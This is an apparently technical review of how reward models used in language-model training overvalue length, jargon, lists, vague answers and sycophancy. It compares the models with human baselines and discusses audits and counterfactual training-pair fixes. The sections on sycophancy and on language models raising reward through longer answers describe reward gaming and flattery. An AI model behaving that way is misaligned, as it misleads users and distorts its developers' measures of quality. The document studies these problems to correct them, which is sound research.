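Comparison with human preferences gives more reason to correct jargon than lists, whereas a developer who looked only at skew would correct lists first and leave jargon alone. People preferred the structured versions as often as the reward models did, so these pairs give no reason to reduce the reward for lists. Jargon has a skew below 50%, meaning the models scored the plain version higher slightly more often than not, but people preferred the plain version far more often. At these rates, miscalibration would be about 49% if the models' choices were unrelated to people's.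 The actual figure is over 50%, so the models' choices did not help predict whether people would prefer plain or technical wording.

Wang and colleagues' two conditions for a bias could miss a case like jargon, because a reward model that penalizes jargon, but less than people do, may not meet the first condition. The gap from the human baseline is the better criterion for deciding what to correct.

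The length result partly supports Reber and colleagues. With double rewrites, the reward models' preference for long answers is fairly mild, at 60%. But people preferred the long version in only a third of pairs, so the models still favor long answers much more than people do.

The training data can also mislead about jargon. Responses with jargon won slightly more than half of the relevant training pairs, yet people chose the version with jargon in only about a fifth of the controlled pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon stands out more when everything else is equal. Jargon in ordinary data may also tend to come with expertise, which the rewrites do not add.

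These reward models' apparent preference for vagueness may be partly a preference for bullet points, since they strongly favor lists. In the example the researchers print, the vague version is a bulleted list of broad headings and the specific version is continuous prose. The example may not be typical, but a developer would want to repeat the measurement with the same formatting in both versions before producing 1,000 rewrites to address vagueness.

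The three evaluators also had high skew and miscalibration, so the problem is not confined to models that output a score.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report correlations between having an attribute and being preferred. The mean over the five attributes is −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. For length, the figures are −0.09 and +0.67. These correlations are hard to reconcile with the table. If exactly one response in each pair has the attribute, a preference rate of s corresponds to a correlation of 2s − 1, so a human baseline of 33.7% should give about −0.33. The researchers presumably computed the correlations differently. The signs agree with the broader finding that reward models favor these attributes more than people do, but the gap is zero for lists and negative for sycophancy, which the averages don't show.

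### How much 100 pairs can show

The 95% margin of error for a share p measured on N pairs is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

With 100 pairs, a share near 50% has a 95% margin of error of 9.8 percentage points. The human baseline for length was 33.7% of 89 pairs, so the true share could plausibly be from 24% to 44%.

The gap between skew and human baseline has its own margin. Because both come from the same pairs, it depends on how often the model and people disagree:

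1.96 × √((miscalibration − gap²)/N)

With 100 pairs, a miscalibration of 40% and no gap, the margin of error is about 12 points. The gaps for length and jargon are 26 and 27 points, with margins of roughly 13 to 16, so both are very likely real, although their size is uncertain. Averaging over four reward models does little to narrow these margins, because the researchers tested all four on the same pairs and against the same votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report margins of 10 to 15 points for the changes after fine-tuning, so those estimates are just as imprecise.

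An audit of this size could not detect a gap of 5 or 10 points. Measuring a gap to within 5 points at 40% miscalibration takes about 615 pairs. Human judgments cost much more than rewriting. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have 25,000 movie reviews rewritten twice, while Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per human judgment. At that rate, three judgments on each of 615 pairs would cost about $1,850 per attribute before fees. A developer who tests many attributes also has to allow for false alarms, since testing 20 attributes with no real gap would produce about one apparent gap at the 95% level.

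The votes are also noisy. Three judges flipping coins would agree unanimously in 25% of pairs. The actual judges were unanimous on length in 14 of 89 pairs (16%) and on sycophancy in 19 of 85 (22%). Judges could also vote for a tie, which lowers the rate expected by chance, so these figures do not mean that they disagreed on purpose, but the agreement is no better than chance. The length votes are probably not pure noise, because the reward models agreed with the majority more often than unrelated choices would. But the overall baseline for length is much more trustworthy than the majority vote on any single pair.

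Bharadwaj and colleagues say that a reward model's skew should ideally be close to the human baseline. That is right if people reliably prefer the long version for some queries and the short version for others. Suppose instead that for every query, each judge has a 40% chance of preferring the long version. The majority of three will then prefer it in about 35% of pairs. A perfect Bradley-Terry reward model would score the long version lower by 0.41 every time, because σ(−0.41) is about 0.40. Its skew would be 0%, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that it undervalues length by 35 points.

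Auditors could avoid this by comparing the share of individual votes for the long version with the average probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to it. In this example both are 40%. The comparison requires the reward model's scores to be on the right scale, which auditors would have to check on ordinary preference pairs.

### Whose preferences set the standard

For four of the attributes, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited judges through Prolific, which supplies participants for online studies. Each study had 300 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom, all fluent in English and screened for this kind of work. Each participant could judge at most three pairs, which keeps one person's taste from dominating the results. But the instruction for adding jargon told GPT-4o to write for "a technically proficient audience", and the judges were a general crowd. A baseline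 of 20.9% may therefore be right for a public chatbot but too low for a tool that engineers use.

Assessing vagueness required expert knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. Their votes were unanimous in 56 of 98 pairs, the highest rate in the audit. Expertise probably accounts for some of this agreement, but the judges knew what the study was about. The rewriting instruction was also to answer "without providing enough detail", so the vague versions were worse almost by definition. Judgments from independent experts would have been more convincing.

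Sycophancy is the clearest case against relying on crowd judgments alone. The judges preferred the agreeable version more often than the reward models did, so a developer who used the judges' preferences as the baseline would make the reward model more sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* had already reported that both people and preference models sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a truthful one. Prolific has since found, in its own research, that pooling everyone's preferences inflates the measured reward for sycophancy to more than double its true size. Because what people enjoy reading may differ from what serves them, the developer needs to decide how the language model should behave on an attribute like this and write that down as the standard.

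A language model is the cheapest judge. Wang and colleagues used one, and they expect the choice of judge to matter little because the biases they found are clearly undesirable. That seems right for triple spaces, but it is less safe to assume for length or jargon, where the evaluators that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had biases of their own. If a reward model prefers jargon in 70% of pairs and the judge prefers it in 65%, the audit will find almost no problem, even if people prefer it in only 21%.

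LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* warns that labels from language model judges introduce bias even when people verify them afterwards. It says synthetic rewrites also introduce bias and do not represent the responses a reward model sees during training. This mismatch with training responses limits any fixed audit.

A sensible compromise is to collect human judgments on about 100 pairs for each attribute and compare the judge with them first. If the judge's preference rate is close to the human rate, it can label the hundreds of further pairs needed to measure a small gap. If the rates are far apart, the developer has to pay for more human judgments on that attribute. Both the judge and the human participants should be able to declare a tie, and the audit should report how often they do, because a tie is useful evidence that a stylistic change makes an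 answer neither better nor worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues lost some of this evidence by dropping between 2 and 15 pairs per attribute because of ties and split votes.

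## Deciding which attributes to vary, in which direction and how many

An audit measures each candidate attribute's skew, human baseline and miscalibration. To choose the augmentation set, the list of attributes that the added pairs will vary, a developer also needs to know whether the human votes are a sensible target and whether a penalty would be right on every kind of prompt. The procedure below combines published findings and is not an established protocol.

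### Four questions about each candidate

1. Does the reward model favor the attribute more than people do? Unless the skew exceeds the human baseline by more than the margin of error, the audit gives no reason to lower the reward.
2. Is the human baseline the right standard? If it is not, as with sycophancy, the developer has to set a target by hand.
3. Do some prompts call for the attribute? If so, a penalty on every prompt will be wrong on those, and the added pairs should favor the attribute on some prompts and penalize it on others.
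4. Can a rewriting model change the attribute alone? If the rewrites also change the content or a second attribute, training will shift the reward for that too. The developer then has to repair the rewriting instruction or leave the attribute out.

Bad rewrites also distort the audit itself, so it makes sense to check them before paying for human judgments.

The timing of the audit also matters. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the score gap within each training pair changed when simple rules neutralized surface features of the chosen response, such as formatting and verbosity, and gave pairs with large changes less weight in training. On RM-Bench, which tests reward models on subtle errors and differences in style, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.0% after ordinary training and 73.1% when the researchers kept remeasuring these changes. Measuring them only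 once gave lower scores than ordinary training, 66.4% when done before training and 67.7% when done after a short warm-up. The experiment reweighted existing pairs in one model and added no new ones, so it is only indirect evidence about choosing attributes. Still, it is a good reason to audit a finished reward model rather than an early checkpoint, and to repeat the audit during fine-tuning.

### Applying the questions to the five audited attributes

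The answers below use the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The two columns just before the choice column are judgments based on the audit's prompts and examples, and other developers could reasonably answer differently.

| Attribute | Model above human baseline? | Baseline a sound standard? | Some prompts call for it? | Can be rewritten alone? | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | Yes, by a wide margin | Mostly | Requests for an overview | Poorly | Penalize, after repairing the rewrites |
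| Jargon | Yes, by 27 points | For a general audience | Technical questions | Fairly well | Penalize on non-technical prompts |
| Length | Yes, by 26 points | Roughly | Requests for detail | Poorly | Vary in both directions, mostly against length |
| Lists | No gap | Yes | Requests for steps or items | Fairly well | Leave out |
| Sycophancy | No, below it | No | When the user is right | Partly | Set a target by hand |

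The numbers strongly support varying vagueness, but the rewrites weaken the case because they change breadth as well as concreteness. The instruction for the vague version is to cover a wider range of aspects with little detail on any of them. The instruction for the specific version is to go deeper on the most relevant aspect at about the same length. Training on these pairs could therefore lower the reward for breadth, which would hurt a user who asks for an overview of a field.

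Whether a response should use more or less jargon depends on who is asking. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o label responses for jargon, they also had it label each query as technical or non-technical. It also recorded whether each query asks for a list. Their published recipe selects pairs using only the response labels, but a developer could use the query labels to decide which response in each pair to prefer.

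For sycophancy, the human baseline is about 50%, but there is good evidence that this is the wrong target. Cheng (2025) reports that sycophantic responses made people more convinced that they were in the right, yet participants rated these responses as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The rewrites can also change more than flattery. In the published example, the sycophantic version praises the user's question but also drops the base answer's mention of research on the benefits of exercise. A reward model trained on that pair could learn to penalize flattery, to reward references to research, or both.

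### What the added pairs changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried all five attributes, including the two for which the audit found no excess. For each one, they applied their rewriting recipe to Skywork pairs in which neither response showed the attribute. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, sampled to match how often the attribute occurs in the training data. They then fine-tuned the four reward models on each attribute's data separately, for three passes.

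The recipe fits length less well than the other attributes. The longer response in each pair is labeled as having the attribute, so hardly any pair could meet the condition that neither response has it. The researchers presumably selected these pairs in some other way. They also limited each input to 512 tokens (word pieces), so the longest padded responses may have been cut off during training.

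Bharadwaj and colleagues report that, on average over the five attributes, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the distance between skew and the human baseline fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But results differed greatly between attributes. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | Too favorable | Too harsh |
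| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.8 (−36.0 to −9.4) | −26 | +4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.1 (−31.1 to −2.9) | −21 | +4 |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) | −9 | +6 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) | −2 | +6 |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) | −3 | +7 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published changes. When the reward model disagrees with the human majority about a pair, it is either too favorable (it scores the version with the attribute higher, but most people prefer the other) or too harsh (the reverse). The human votes stay the same, so the change in skew equals the change in "too favorable" minus the change in "too harsh", and the change in miscalibration equals their sum. Solving these two equations gives the figures in the table, which are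 rounded.

Fine-tuning made every attribute's reward model harsher, which always added some errors of excessive harshness. For vagueness and jargon, it added few errors compared with the number it removed. For length, the added errors cancel almost two thirds of the benefit. For lists and sycophancy, it added more errors than it removed, and miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

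Neither rise exceeds sampling error, nor does the small fall for length, so only vagueness and jargon show a clear improvement in agreement with people. The published intervals are somewhat too wide because they treat the results before and after fine-tuning as independent samples, although both come from the same pairs. A pair-by-pair comparison would be more precise. For lists, at least 10% of the verdicts must have changed to produce the fall in skew. If exactly 10% changed, the margin of error for a single reward model would be about 6 points, still larger than the 4.7-point rise. Averaging over four models could reduce that margin, so a small real rise is quite possible.

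There is also an arithmetic reason to expect miscalibration to rise for lists. The skew and the human baseline were both 89.5%, so lowering the skew by 10 points necessarily opened a 10-point gap between them, and miscalibration can never be smaller than that gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection, which means pushing a reward model's preference for an attribute below the warranted level. That explanation seems right for lists, but it holds for sycophancy only if the judges' preference for agreement is the warranted level. A developer who rejects that standard could see the lower skew as an improvement.

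This evidence is consistent with leaving out attributes that the reward model does not overvalue, but it supports the rule only weakly because it rests on five attributes and two rises that may be noise.

### Why a penalty leaves disagreement behind

Suppose people want a list when they ask what to pack for a ski trip, and prose when they ask how the First World War began. A reward model scores the list version 0.6 higher than the prose version for the packing question and 0.8 higher for the history question, so it ranks the history answers incorrectly. Lowering the reward for lists by 0.7 makes both rankings wrong. Lowering it by 1.0 corrects the history ranking but makes the packing ranking wrong. No single reduction gets both right, although a reduction of the right size could make the overall skew toward lists match the human baseline exactly.

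The results for length are similar. On balance, about 61% of the changed verdicts were corrections and 39% were new errors. Before fine-tuning, people preferred the short version in at most 58% of the pairs where the reward models scored the long one higher, so flipping verdicts at random among those pairs would have done about as well. For jargon, 83% of the changes were corrections, against at least 80% for random flips. Fine-tuning on the counterfactual pairs seems to have lowered the reward for length and jargon fairly evenly across prompts. This worked much better for jargon because people preferred the plain version much more consistently than the short one. These are rough figures from about 90 pairs per attribute.

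The training loss makes this problem worse because it keeps pushing the two scores apart, however wide the gap already is. When the plain response leads by 3 points, a pair still has about a tenth of the effect it has at equal scores. Only the number of pairs, the length of training and the rest of the data limit how large the penalty becomes.

A mixture of directions does have a stopping point. Suppose a share s of otherwise similar pairs ranks the version with the attribute higher, and the remaining pairs rank it lower. The average Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the version with the attribute scores higher by

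d = log(s / (1 − s))

This gives −1.33 for a target of 20.9% (the human baseline for jargon) and −0.68 for a target of 33.7% (the human baseline for length). As in the audit, individual votes are a better guide here than majority votes.

This random mixing controls only the overall rate. To reduce disagreement on individual pairs, the direction has to depend on something the reward model can detect in the prompt or the response. For lists, this requires pairs where the list version wins if the user asked for steps and loses if the user asked for an explanation. The recipe's 250 ordinary examples may have contained some winning lists, but evidently not enough to keep the skew at the human level.

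Whether a pair should penalize or reward hedging depends on whether the answer is correct, not on the prompt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) proposes that a reward model capable of a task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged incorrect answer and finally a direct incorrect one. Pairs that follow this ranking would penalize hedging on correct answers and reward it on incorrect ones. If every pair penalized hedging, the model would learn to prefer direct incorrect answers to hedged incorrect ones.

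Where neither version is better, a tie label is the simplest choice. Srivastava and colleagues add ties partly to counteract spurious changes that their own quality rewrites may introduce. But training on ties teaches indifference to an attribute, so it would undercorrect one that people dislike, such as jargon in answers for a general audience. One-directional penalties are reasonable in that case, as long as the developer checks the skew during training and stops near the target.

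### Overcorrection outside counterfactual pairs

Overcorrection also seems to have occurred in released reward models whose developers used other methods. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on grade-school math problems. For each problem, they had a language model produce an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a concise correct solution (171 words) and a lengthened version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should score the concise and lengthened solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

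An older model based on DeBERTa did much better with the long version, which is the classic verbosity bias. Several newer models did worse with it, and sometimes scored a shorter incorrect solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues point out that the developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity. That is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not include the same models trained on uncurated data. Some penalty for padding a solution to nearly three times its length is fair, but it should not outweigh correctness.

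*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how this can affect a language model trained on the scores. The correction, again not a set of training pairs, subtracts a length curve from the score. Without it, the trained language model shortened its responses by 35%, and with the full correction it lengthened them by 34%. The answers did not improve in either case, and three of the four runs in the comparison ended below where they had started. A developer should therefore treat a preference for short answers after fine-tuning as seriously as the preference for long answers that prompted the correction.

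### Ranking attributes for a new dataset

Human judgments are the expensive part of an audit, so it would help to know which attributes to collect them for first. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ranks attributes using only responses and reward scores, without data on which responses people prefer.

BiasReducer edits a trained reward model without adding training pairs. It changes only the weights of the reward head, the final layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the model's internal state. Its results can suggest which attributes affect the scores on a dataset, but they do not show what fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs would achieve.

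The researchers first prepared corrections for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. For each one, they trained a detector that uses the reward model's internal state to estimate how strongly a response shows the attribute. They then computed an adjustment to the reward head that makes the score depend less on whatever varies with the detector's estimate. They chose the adjustment strength that changed scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by at most two percentage points.

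For a new dataset, the method computes two numbers for each attribute a:

G(a) = |covariance of the reward score with the detector's estimate of a|

I(a) = average absolute change in the reward score under the correction for a

It ranks the attributes from high to low on each number and adds the two ranks. If length ranks first on G and second on I, its sum is 3, so it has priority over formatting, which ranks third on G and first on I for a sum of 4. It adds ranks rather than raw values because G and I have different units. Using both numbers helps because a correction can change scores a lot even if the original scores barely vary with the attribute on that dataset, or change them little even if the original scores vary a lot.

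Liu and colleagues tested the ranking with five reward models on the seven subsets of JudgeBiasBench, for 35 cases in total. In each case, they used the benchmark's labels afterwards to find the correction that would have helped most. The corrections selected by the rank sum included the most helpful one in 30 cases (86%), compared with 26 (74%) for the score change alone and 25 (71%) for the covariance alone.

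These figures are less impressive than they look, because the method could select up to four corrections per case, and four picked at random from seven would include the best one 57% of the time. The rank sum also beat the score change by only four cases. Even if it had won every case where the two rules differed, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. On JudgeBiasBench itself, the covariance alone improved accuracy more on average than the rank sum did, by 7.4 points against 6.9. The rank sum did better on the other two benchmarks, so it is a sensible default but not clearly superior.

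The rankings varied with the data. For the Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters, sycophancy came first on the hard part of RM-Bench and length came first on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 pairs drawn from real human votes. On Arena-StyleConflict, correcting for length raised accuracy by 16.4 points, while correcting for sycophancy raised it by 6.1. A developer who copies an attribute list from another project could therefore miss much of the benefit. However, on the hard part of RM-Bench, reusing the single correction that had worked best on the original data gained 6.6 points on average over the five reward models, slightly more than the 6.2 points gained by choosing a correction specifically for that dataset.

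More fundamentally, neither number measures whether an attribute is rewarded too much. In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, both the reward models and people strongly favored lists. Ranking attributes by their influence on the score would probably put formatting near the top, even though there was nothing to correct. The benchmarks would not reveal that correcting it was a mistake. In every Arena-StyleConflict pair, the preferred response is much shorter than the other and no more heavily formatted, so a model that always picked the shorter one would score 100%. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but a human baseline is still needed.

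The ranking is therefore most useful for deciding which attributes to audit first. It needs little data. With 100 response pairs per subset, Liu and colleagues got the same top attribute as with all available pairs in 89% of trials, and with 200 pairs they did so in 97%. Someone who plans to add training pairs can build a similar ranking without editing the model, by replacing the detector in G with word counts or list counts, and I with the average absolute score change caused by a rewrite. The BiasReducer experiments did not test that version.

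### How many attributes to vary

Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 pairs for each attribute. The skew figures after the separate runs are derived from the changes reported above.

| Attribute | Skew before | Skew after separate run | Skew after joint run | Fall in miscalibration, separate | Fall in miscalibration, joint |
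| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 60.1% | 44.9% | 45.2% | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 21.7% | just over 23% | 17.1 | 15.1 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | about 31% | 38.5% | 22.8 | 17.9 |

With half to two thirds as many pairs per attribute, the joint run matched the separate run for length and came close for jargon. It helped less with vagueness, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9% on average. Three attributes can therefore share one fine-tuning run without clear interference. The test was favorable, though, because the researchers chose these three after seeing them improve in the separate runs. They did not try all five together, or compare sets of two, three and four.

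BiasReducer gives a finer comparison, again for edits to the reward head. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points averaged across five reward models, as the maximum number of combined corrections rises.

| Maximum number of corrections | RM-Bench, hard part | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 17.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 18.5 | 6.5 |
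| 4 | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 17.4 | 7.1 |

A single correction accounts for most of the gain. Allowing a second one adds between 0.4 and 2.2 points, and going from two to six changes the averages by less than one point on every benchmark. This is partly because the limit on lost accuracy applies to all corrections combined, so later ones often have to be weak. On the hard part of RM-Bench, for example, the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model received its sycophancy correction at a strength of 0.875 and its confidence correction at only 0.25.

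The averages hide how much an individual model's gain can change with the number of corrections. On Arena-StyleConflict, InternLM2-7B gained 16.3 points with one correction, 7.1 with up to two and 20.1 with up to six. The Skywork model gained 20.8 points with up to three and 13.0 with up to six. A developer therefore has to find the right number by testing on the reward model in question rather than relying on the average.

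With counterfactual pairs, each further attribute also requires several hundred rewrites and a set of human judgments. A reasonable plan is to start with the two or three attributes that exceed a trustworthy baseline by the widest margin, fine-tune on them together, and repeat the audit for every candidate before adding another. That audit should include attributes that were already close to the human baseline, since a penalty meant for another attribute could do the most harm there.

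## Length, markdown structure and tone

Length, markdown structure and tone each cover several edits, and one edit may change a reward model's score while another does not. A developer therefore has to choose a specific edit, such as repeating a sentence or deleting bold markers, and then work out which prompts call for the attribute.

### Padding and added information

A response can be longer because it uses more words for the same content or because it has more content. Liu and colleagues separate these, at least partly, in their list of corrections. They define length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses regardless of quality, and verbosity bias as a preference for needless detail or repetition. Padding almost never improves an answer, but added information often does, for example when the user asks for detail or has a technical problem.

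*A Long Way to Go* showed in 2023 that much of the reward gained in training can come from longer responses. The researchers trained language models against reward models on three tasks, grouped the responses by length in 20-token ranges, and compared the average reward within each group before and after training. Gains within a group owe little to length. On long-form question answering, these gains made up only 2% of the total increase in reward, and the rest came from a shift toward longer responses. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, they made up 53%, perhaps partly because responses there were already near the length limit.

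The researchers then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for being close to a target length. On question answering, the resulting language model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for a model trained with the learned reward model. The judges were language models, which may favor length. But length did not fully explain the improvement, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, although those responses were even longer.

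One remedy is to balance the preference data so that the longer response wins as often as it loses. On question answering, this reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On a dialogue dataset, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Data augmentation worked better on question answering, where it halved the correlation to 0.35, with accuracy at 62.5%. These models are old and small, but the result is a reason to add pairs rather than discard them.

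### A large augmentation study for length

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) applies counterfactual augmentation to length in a five-step procedure. It uses about 412,000 training pairs, many more than Bharadwaj and colleagues used.

1. They took 699,000 preference pairs from RLHFlow, an open collection, kept those where the preferred response was clearly longer, and sampled 50,000.
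2. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the responses in two ways. "Content-fixed" rewrites add or remove filler, redundant words and repeated sentences until the response is about as long as the other one in its pair. "Length-fixed" rewrites keep the length and change the content, for example by removing or replacing details.
3. A classifier checked whether the rewrites had preserved the meaning where they should. It rejected fewer than 1% of about 945,000 rewrites.
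4. A reward model ranked each original pair, then ranked it again with a content-fixed rewrite in place of one response. If the ranking reversed for more than half of the rewrites, the researchers counted the pair as length-biased. This happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%).
5. For each biased pair, they added the reversed rankings to the training data, along with pairs that rank a response above a version of the same length with worse content.

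A reward model might score the padded answer "Exercise is good for the heart, and where the heart is concerned, exercise is certainly a good thing" above "Regular exercise strengthens the heart, lowers blood pressure and improves sleep." The padded answer could be cut to 11 words, the same length as the other, to read "Exercise is certainly a good thing where the heart is concerned." If the reward model scores this shortened version below the answer with three benefits, the new training pair ranks them in that order.

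The 47% figure probably overstates the share in ordinary data, because the sample contained only pairs where the longer response had won. It also may not carry over to a well-trained reward model, because Kim and colleagues call the scoring model OpenLLaMA-3B, the same name they use for the untuned base language model. The new labels come from the scoring model's rankings, with no human check. If GPT-4o-mini dropped a useful fact while shortening a response, the new label would penalize the response for the omission.

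A more basic difficulty is that the two responses in each added pair have about the same length, so in a weighted-sum model the pair does not directly change the weight on length. That weight can fall only indirectly, as the reward model relearns how to score content. The results below fit this account. "Light fine-tuning" means LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The first column covers Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred a much shorter response. The RewardBench 2 column is the average of the five published category scores.

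| Reward model | Accuracy when the shorter response is better | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 24.9% | 48.6% | 29.3% |
| Light fine-tuning on the added pairs | 24.8% | 49.7% | 28.8% |
| Full fine-tuning on the added pairs | 49.3% | 50.6% | 27.6% |
| Base language model trained on the added pairs | 50.8% | 48.6% | 27.7% |

Light fine-tuning on the same data did not reduce the model's preference for longer responses. After full fine-tuning, the model chose the longer response about half the time, down from three times out of four. This removes the length preference but does not show that the model can tell which response is better. RewardBench accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, both before and after. Kim and colleagues note that scores became more balanced across categories, but this happened because they converged on 50%, with chat falling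 from 71.8% to 49.1% and safety rising from 33.4% to 52.9%. A model that had lost most of its preferences would show the same pattern. On RewardBench 2, the fine-tuned model would look better than the original if compared with the original's published average of 25.0%, but the original's category scores average 29.3%.

The results for language models trained on these scores are much stronger. They were tested on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a language model picks the better of two responses. With the original reward model, responses averaged 2,048 in length and beat those of Llama-2-7B-chat 28.5% of the time. With the fully fine-tuned reward model, the average length was 1,118 and the win rate was 32.6%. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Shorter responses alone do not explain the improvement, because ODIN, an earlier method that separates content from style inside the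 reward model, produced similarly short responses and won only 11.3% of the time. Perhaps the reward model learned from the length-fixed pairs to detect missing or wrong details in the kind of text this language model writes. That would explain why the two sets of results differ, but the study does not test it.

### When to vary length

Length is a good candidate to vary. In the audit described earlier, reward models favored long answers much more than people did, and Kim and colleagues obtained shorter responses without a loss in win rate. But a uniform correction for length also reduces the reward for useful detail.

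A correction that uses no training pairs clearly shows this drawback. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a calibration method that estimates how much of each score depends on length and subtracts that amount. They used RM-Bench, which has an easy part, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and a hard part, where the wrong answer does. For the reward model FsfairX, calibration raised accuracy on the hard part from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on the easy part from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

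A developer who varies length should therefore write separate pairs for padding and for information. In the padding pairs, the padded response loses to the original or ties with it. In the information pairs, a longer response that adds relevant facts wins on prompts that ask for detail. Length-fixed pairs like those of Kim and colleagues are a useful supplement because they reward content when length can't indicate which response is preferred. The developer should also instruct the rewriting model to keep formatting constant. Kim and colleagues list format changes among their ways of varying length, so some of their length pairs may also differ in formatting.

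### Four kinds of markdown structure

Markdown is the plain-text markup that chat interfaces turn into bold text, lists and headers. Removing all of it at once is easy, but some elements are harder to edit cleanly than others. The last two columns below are judgments, not measurements.

| Element | Rewriting operation | What else changes | Prompts that call for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | Add or delete the asterisks | Almost nothing | Instructions with a warning or a key term |
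| Lists | Turn items into sentences, or the reverse | Connecting words, line breaks, some length | Steps, options, things to pack |
| Headers | Delete the header or turn it into an opening phrase | The header's own words, line breaks | Long answers that people will search through |
| Paragraph breaks | Join or split paragraphs | Almost nothing | Most answers longer than a few sentences |

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, were early to test such elements one by one. For each element, they collected 200 responses that contained it, removed it, and measured how often a model preferred the original, counting ties as half. The table covers five of their seven models. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic are language models used as judges, and the other three are reward models.

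| Model | Bold | List | Link | Exclamation mark | Emoji | Affirmative opener |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 80.5% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 97.3% | 85.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 34.5% | 55.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 28.5% | 15.0% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias model | 77.5% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 38.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |

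Bold is the only element that all five models strongly favor. For the others, the size and often the direction of the preference depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the ideal, which assumes that a pattern makes a response neither better nor worse. That assumption is often reasonable for bold, but a list can make steps easier to follow, and no people judged these pairs.

The last two rows show that preferences for attributes outside an augmentation set can shift in either direction. The OffsetBias model is FsfairX fine-tuned on the *OffsetBias* data, which did not target formatting. Its preference for bold fell by 18 points, while its preference for lists rose by 15.5.

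Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to create a formatting preference. They removed all responses with lists from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest, and found that it preferred lists in 51% of test pairs. Adding pairs where the list version wins raised this to 71.5% when they made up 0.14% of the training data, which was at most about 100 pairs. Ten times as many raised it only to 79.5%. Bold needed more data. The preference for it rose from 57.5% to 61% with the smallest number of added pairs, but reached 88% when they made up 0.7% of the data. The experiment only added a bias, but a few hundred pairs that all penalize lists could presumably move a reward model just as far in the other direction. A developer should check the list preference after the first hundred or so pairs.

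### Formatting on broad and how-to prompts

The list measurements on Skywork-V2-8B described earlier come from a test of seven elements. Wang and colleagues told the rewriting models to preserve length, tone, facts and all other formatting. The table gives the average change in score when a rewrite adds each element, with 95% margins of error.

| Element | Broad mixture | How-to guides |
| --- | --- | --- |
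| Bold | +0.39 ± 0.09 | +1.04 ± 0.17 |
| Italics | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 |
| List | +0.02 ± 0.14 | +2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Link | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Exclamation mark | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Affirmative opener | −0.48 ± 0.08 | −0.86 ± 0.16 |
| Emoji | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

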